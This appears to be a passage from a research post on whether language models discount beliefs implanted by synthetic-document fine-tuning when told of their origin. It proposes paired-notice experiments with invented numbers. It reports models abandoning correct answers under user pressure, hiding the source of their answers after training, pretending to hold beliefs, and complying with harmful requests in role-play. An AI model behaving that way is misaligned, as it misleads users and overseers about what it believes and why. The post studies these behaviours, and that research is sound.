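Models often change their answers without good reason. Agolli cites studies in which models abandoned correct answers after a user challenged them. In other work, models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The study of confidence and contrary advice also found that models gave the advice more weight than Bayes' theorem would justify. In one of Sadhu and colleagues' easier sets of conversations, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36%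 of the irrelevant facts.

A model's explanation of its answer can't settle whether it was obeying. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it usually named the prompt as its source. This made its compliance easy to spot, but training can remove such acknowledgements. Sutradhar and Roger warn that rewarding a model for not mentioning the prompt may have taught it to hide its source without changing what it believed. Likewise, a model that switches to 350°F and explains how sugar browns, without mentioning the notice, may still be complying with the researcher.

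A model may drop a belief after the notice because the claim is implausible, rather than because it was told the belief was implanted. This is mainly a concern for egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law, which the gravity model could reject without any notice. Asking the model to reconsider, without giving it the notice, would show how much its belief can fall anyway.

Role-play could mislead a researcher when a model drops a belief after being told it was implanted. The model might have been playing along with the fabricated documents from the start and stopped once it was told about them. Or it might still believe the claim and be pretending to have accepted the correction.

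An informal experiment showed that a model can easily pass tests of belief by pretending. When a system prompt told the model to pretend that honey spoils, it scored 100% on all four belief measures that Wang and colleagues had used. The experimenter then proposed a check based on harm. Developers train models not to help people hurt themselves, so a model that is only pretending should stop when the pretence becomes dangerous, while one that believes the claim should carry on.

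To test whether the prospect of harm distinguishes a model that believes a claim from one that only pretends to, an experimenter fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents that treated bleach as a good sports drink. The test questions came from imaginary users who made clear that they were about to drink it undiluted. The experimenter expected the fine-tuned model to go along with them and the other versions to refuse, but the results did not match. A researcher with experience of synthetic document fine-tuning replied that the model had probably never learned the claim properly, since it also scored very low on two ordinary measures of belief. Some of the documents might have contradicted the claim. If the model had not learned the claim, the experiment could not show whether harm distinguishes belief from pretence.

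The same researcher suggested implanting a claim that is harmless by itself and dangerous only when combined with a particular plan. For example, a model that believes uranium is lighter than air might tell someone that it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models kept to some false claims in harmful situations more than a model pretending to believe them did, which gives the general idea some support.

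Harm is still an imperfect check, because models sometimes do harmful things while playing a role. The experimenter later found that the reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request in an invented scenario, even when a label marked the scenario as fiction and R1 noted this in its reasoning. A simpler check after a notice is to compare what the model says with what it does. If it tells a researcher 350°F but then writes 450°F into an oven controller without comment, the notice has probably changed little beyond what the model says in conversation.

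### A controlled test

A model that is obeying, role-playing or reconsidering an implausible claim could react in much the same way to any notice about its training. A better test would compare its reactions to two notices that differ only in the origin they give for the belief. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the cake model asserts 450°F in 90% of its answers, but in only 50% after a notice that calls its training documents "fabricated". Suppose also that an identical copy receives the same notice with "fact-checked" in place of "fabricated", and its figure falls from 90% to 55%. Learning that someone checked the temperature is no reason to doubt it, so 35 of the 40 points in the first drop must reflect something else, such as the mention of special training or a guess about what the researcher wants, and only the other 5 reflect the claim that the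 documents were fabricated. A researcher who tested only the first notice would report all 40 points as discounting.

Chance could easily produce a 5-point difference, which is about one standard error with 200 answers per notice. Researchers would need about 770 answers per notice for a 95% confidence interval around the difference to exclude zero, and more if many of the answers concerned the same claim.

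Even those 5 points might come from the word "fabricated", which suggests that the temperature is wrong as well as badly supported. The two notices should match in tone and leave open whether the claim is true. One could read "We trained you on documents about baking, and chose between two temperatures by tossing a coin." The other would replace "tossing a coin" with "baking test cakes". The results of test cakes depend on what temperature cakes need, unlike the result of a coin toss.

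Researchers should let the model answer that it doesn't know, and count that answer separately from a denial. They should also set practical tasks alongside questions about confidence, because a study Agolli cites found that models' stated confidence did not guide their decisions about when to abstain.

Researchers would then give the same pair of notices about beliefs from the model's ordinary training. Some of these notices would be false, but the model can't check that. Its response should depend on how far it trusts the researchers and how much other support the belief has. A model that trusts them should respond roughly as follows:

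| Belief | After the notice about the coin | After the notice about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted, with little other support | Large fall, often to "I don't know" | Little or no change |
| Implanted, with strong evidence against it | Return to the earlier answer | Smaller fall, or none |
| From ordinary training, with little other support | Large fall | Little or no change |
| From ordinary training, with strong other support | Slight fall | Little or no change |

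Some of the implanted claims should be true. Researchers could take real events from after the knowledge cutoff and pair them with false events that the original model considered equally likely. If the model has no other information about these events, the notice about the coin should lower its confidence in the true and false claims equally. A model that gave up only the false ones would be using some other clue, such as an invented detail that didn't fit. If researchers had implanted only false claims, they would have mistaken this for good reasoning about what caused its beliefs.

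Agolli proposes a similar separation for testing how AI agents respond to warnings about their work. The test cases would include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning, so that a model couldn't succeed just by detecting which conclusions are true. In an SDF experiment, the first kind could be a true claim chosen by a coin toss, and the second could be a claim that somebody had checked carefully but got wrong. A model that kept the second claim after being told about the check would be responding well, even though the claim is false.

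To help detect obedience, Agolli would also independently vary whether the warnings are correct, how reliable their source has proven, and how assertively they are worded. A more reliable source is a good reason to change a belief more, but a more forceful tone is not. If blunt wording lowered belief in 450°F more than the difference between the coin and the test cakes did, the model would be responding mainly to pressure.

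Researchers could also give a model a false notice about a well-supported belief, such as telling it that they chose its belief that water boils at 100°C at sea level by coin toss. The model should become only slightly less sure, because so much else it knows about cooking, weather and thermometers supports the figure. A model that dropped this belief as readily as an implanted one would be too easily persuaded to give up true beliefs, even if it had done well on the cake claim.

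| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Implanted beliefs fall after the notice about the coin and hold after the notice about testing | The model uses what it learned about the cause |
| Implanted and well-supported beliefs fall equally after both notices | It reacts to any news about its training, or does what it thinks the researcher wants |
| Implausible implants fall after both notices, and other beliefs hold | The notices prompt it to look again at claims that conflict with its other knowledge |
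| Implanted and well-supported beliefs fall equally after the notice about the coin, and both hold after the notice about testing | It attends to the cause but neglects its other evidence |
| No belief falls, although the model can explain why a coin toss is poor evidence | It distrusts the notices, fails to connect them to its beliefs, or doesn't use what it knows |

If the notice doesn't weaken any of the model's beliefs, researchers can test the remaining explanations by asking the model how likely the notice is to be true, naming the implanted claim, supplying contrary evidence and turning on the model's thinking mode. A model that still kept its implanted beliefs, and also misjudged the story about another model, would probably lack the ability to discount beliefs it is told were implanted.

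If a model's confidence falls only after the notice about the coin, researchers would still need one more check, because the model may have learned from ordinary text that people distrust things decided by a coin toss. They could replace the coin with a less familiar process that is just as insensitive to the truth, such as choosing the temperature by whether an office door's number was odd or even. A model that discounts 450°F after being told about the coin but not the door has probably learned which phrases go with unreliable claims, without working out whether the process would have given the same answer if the claim were false.
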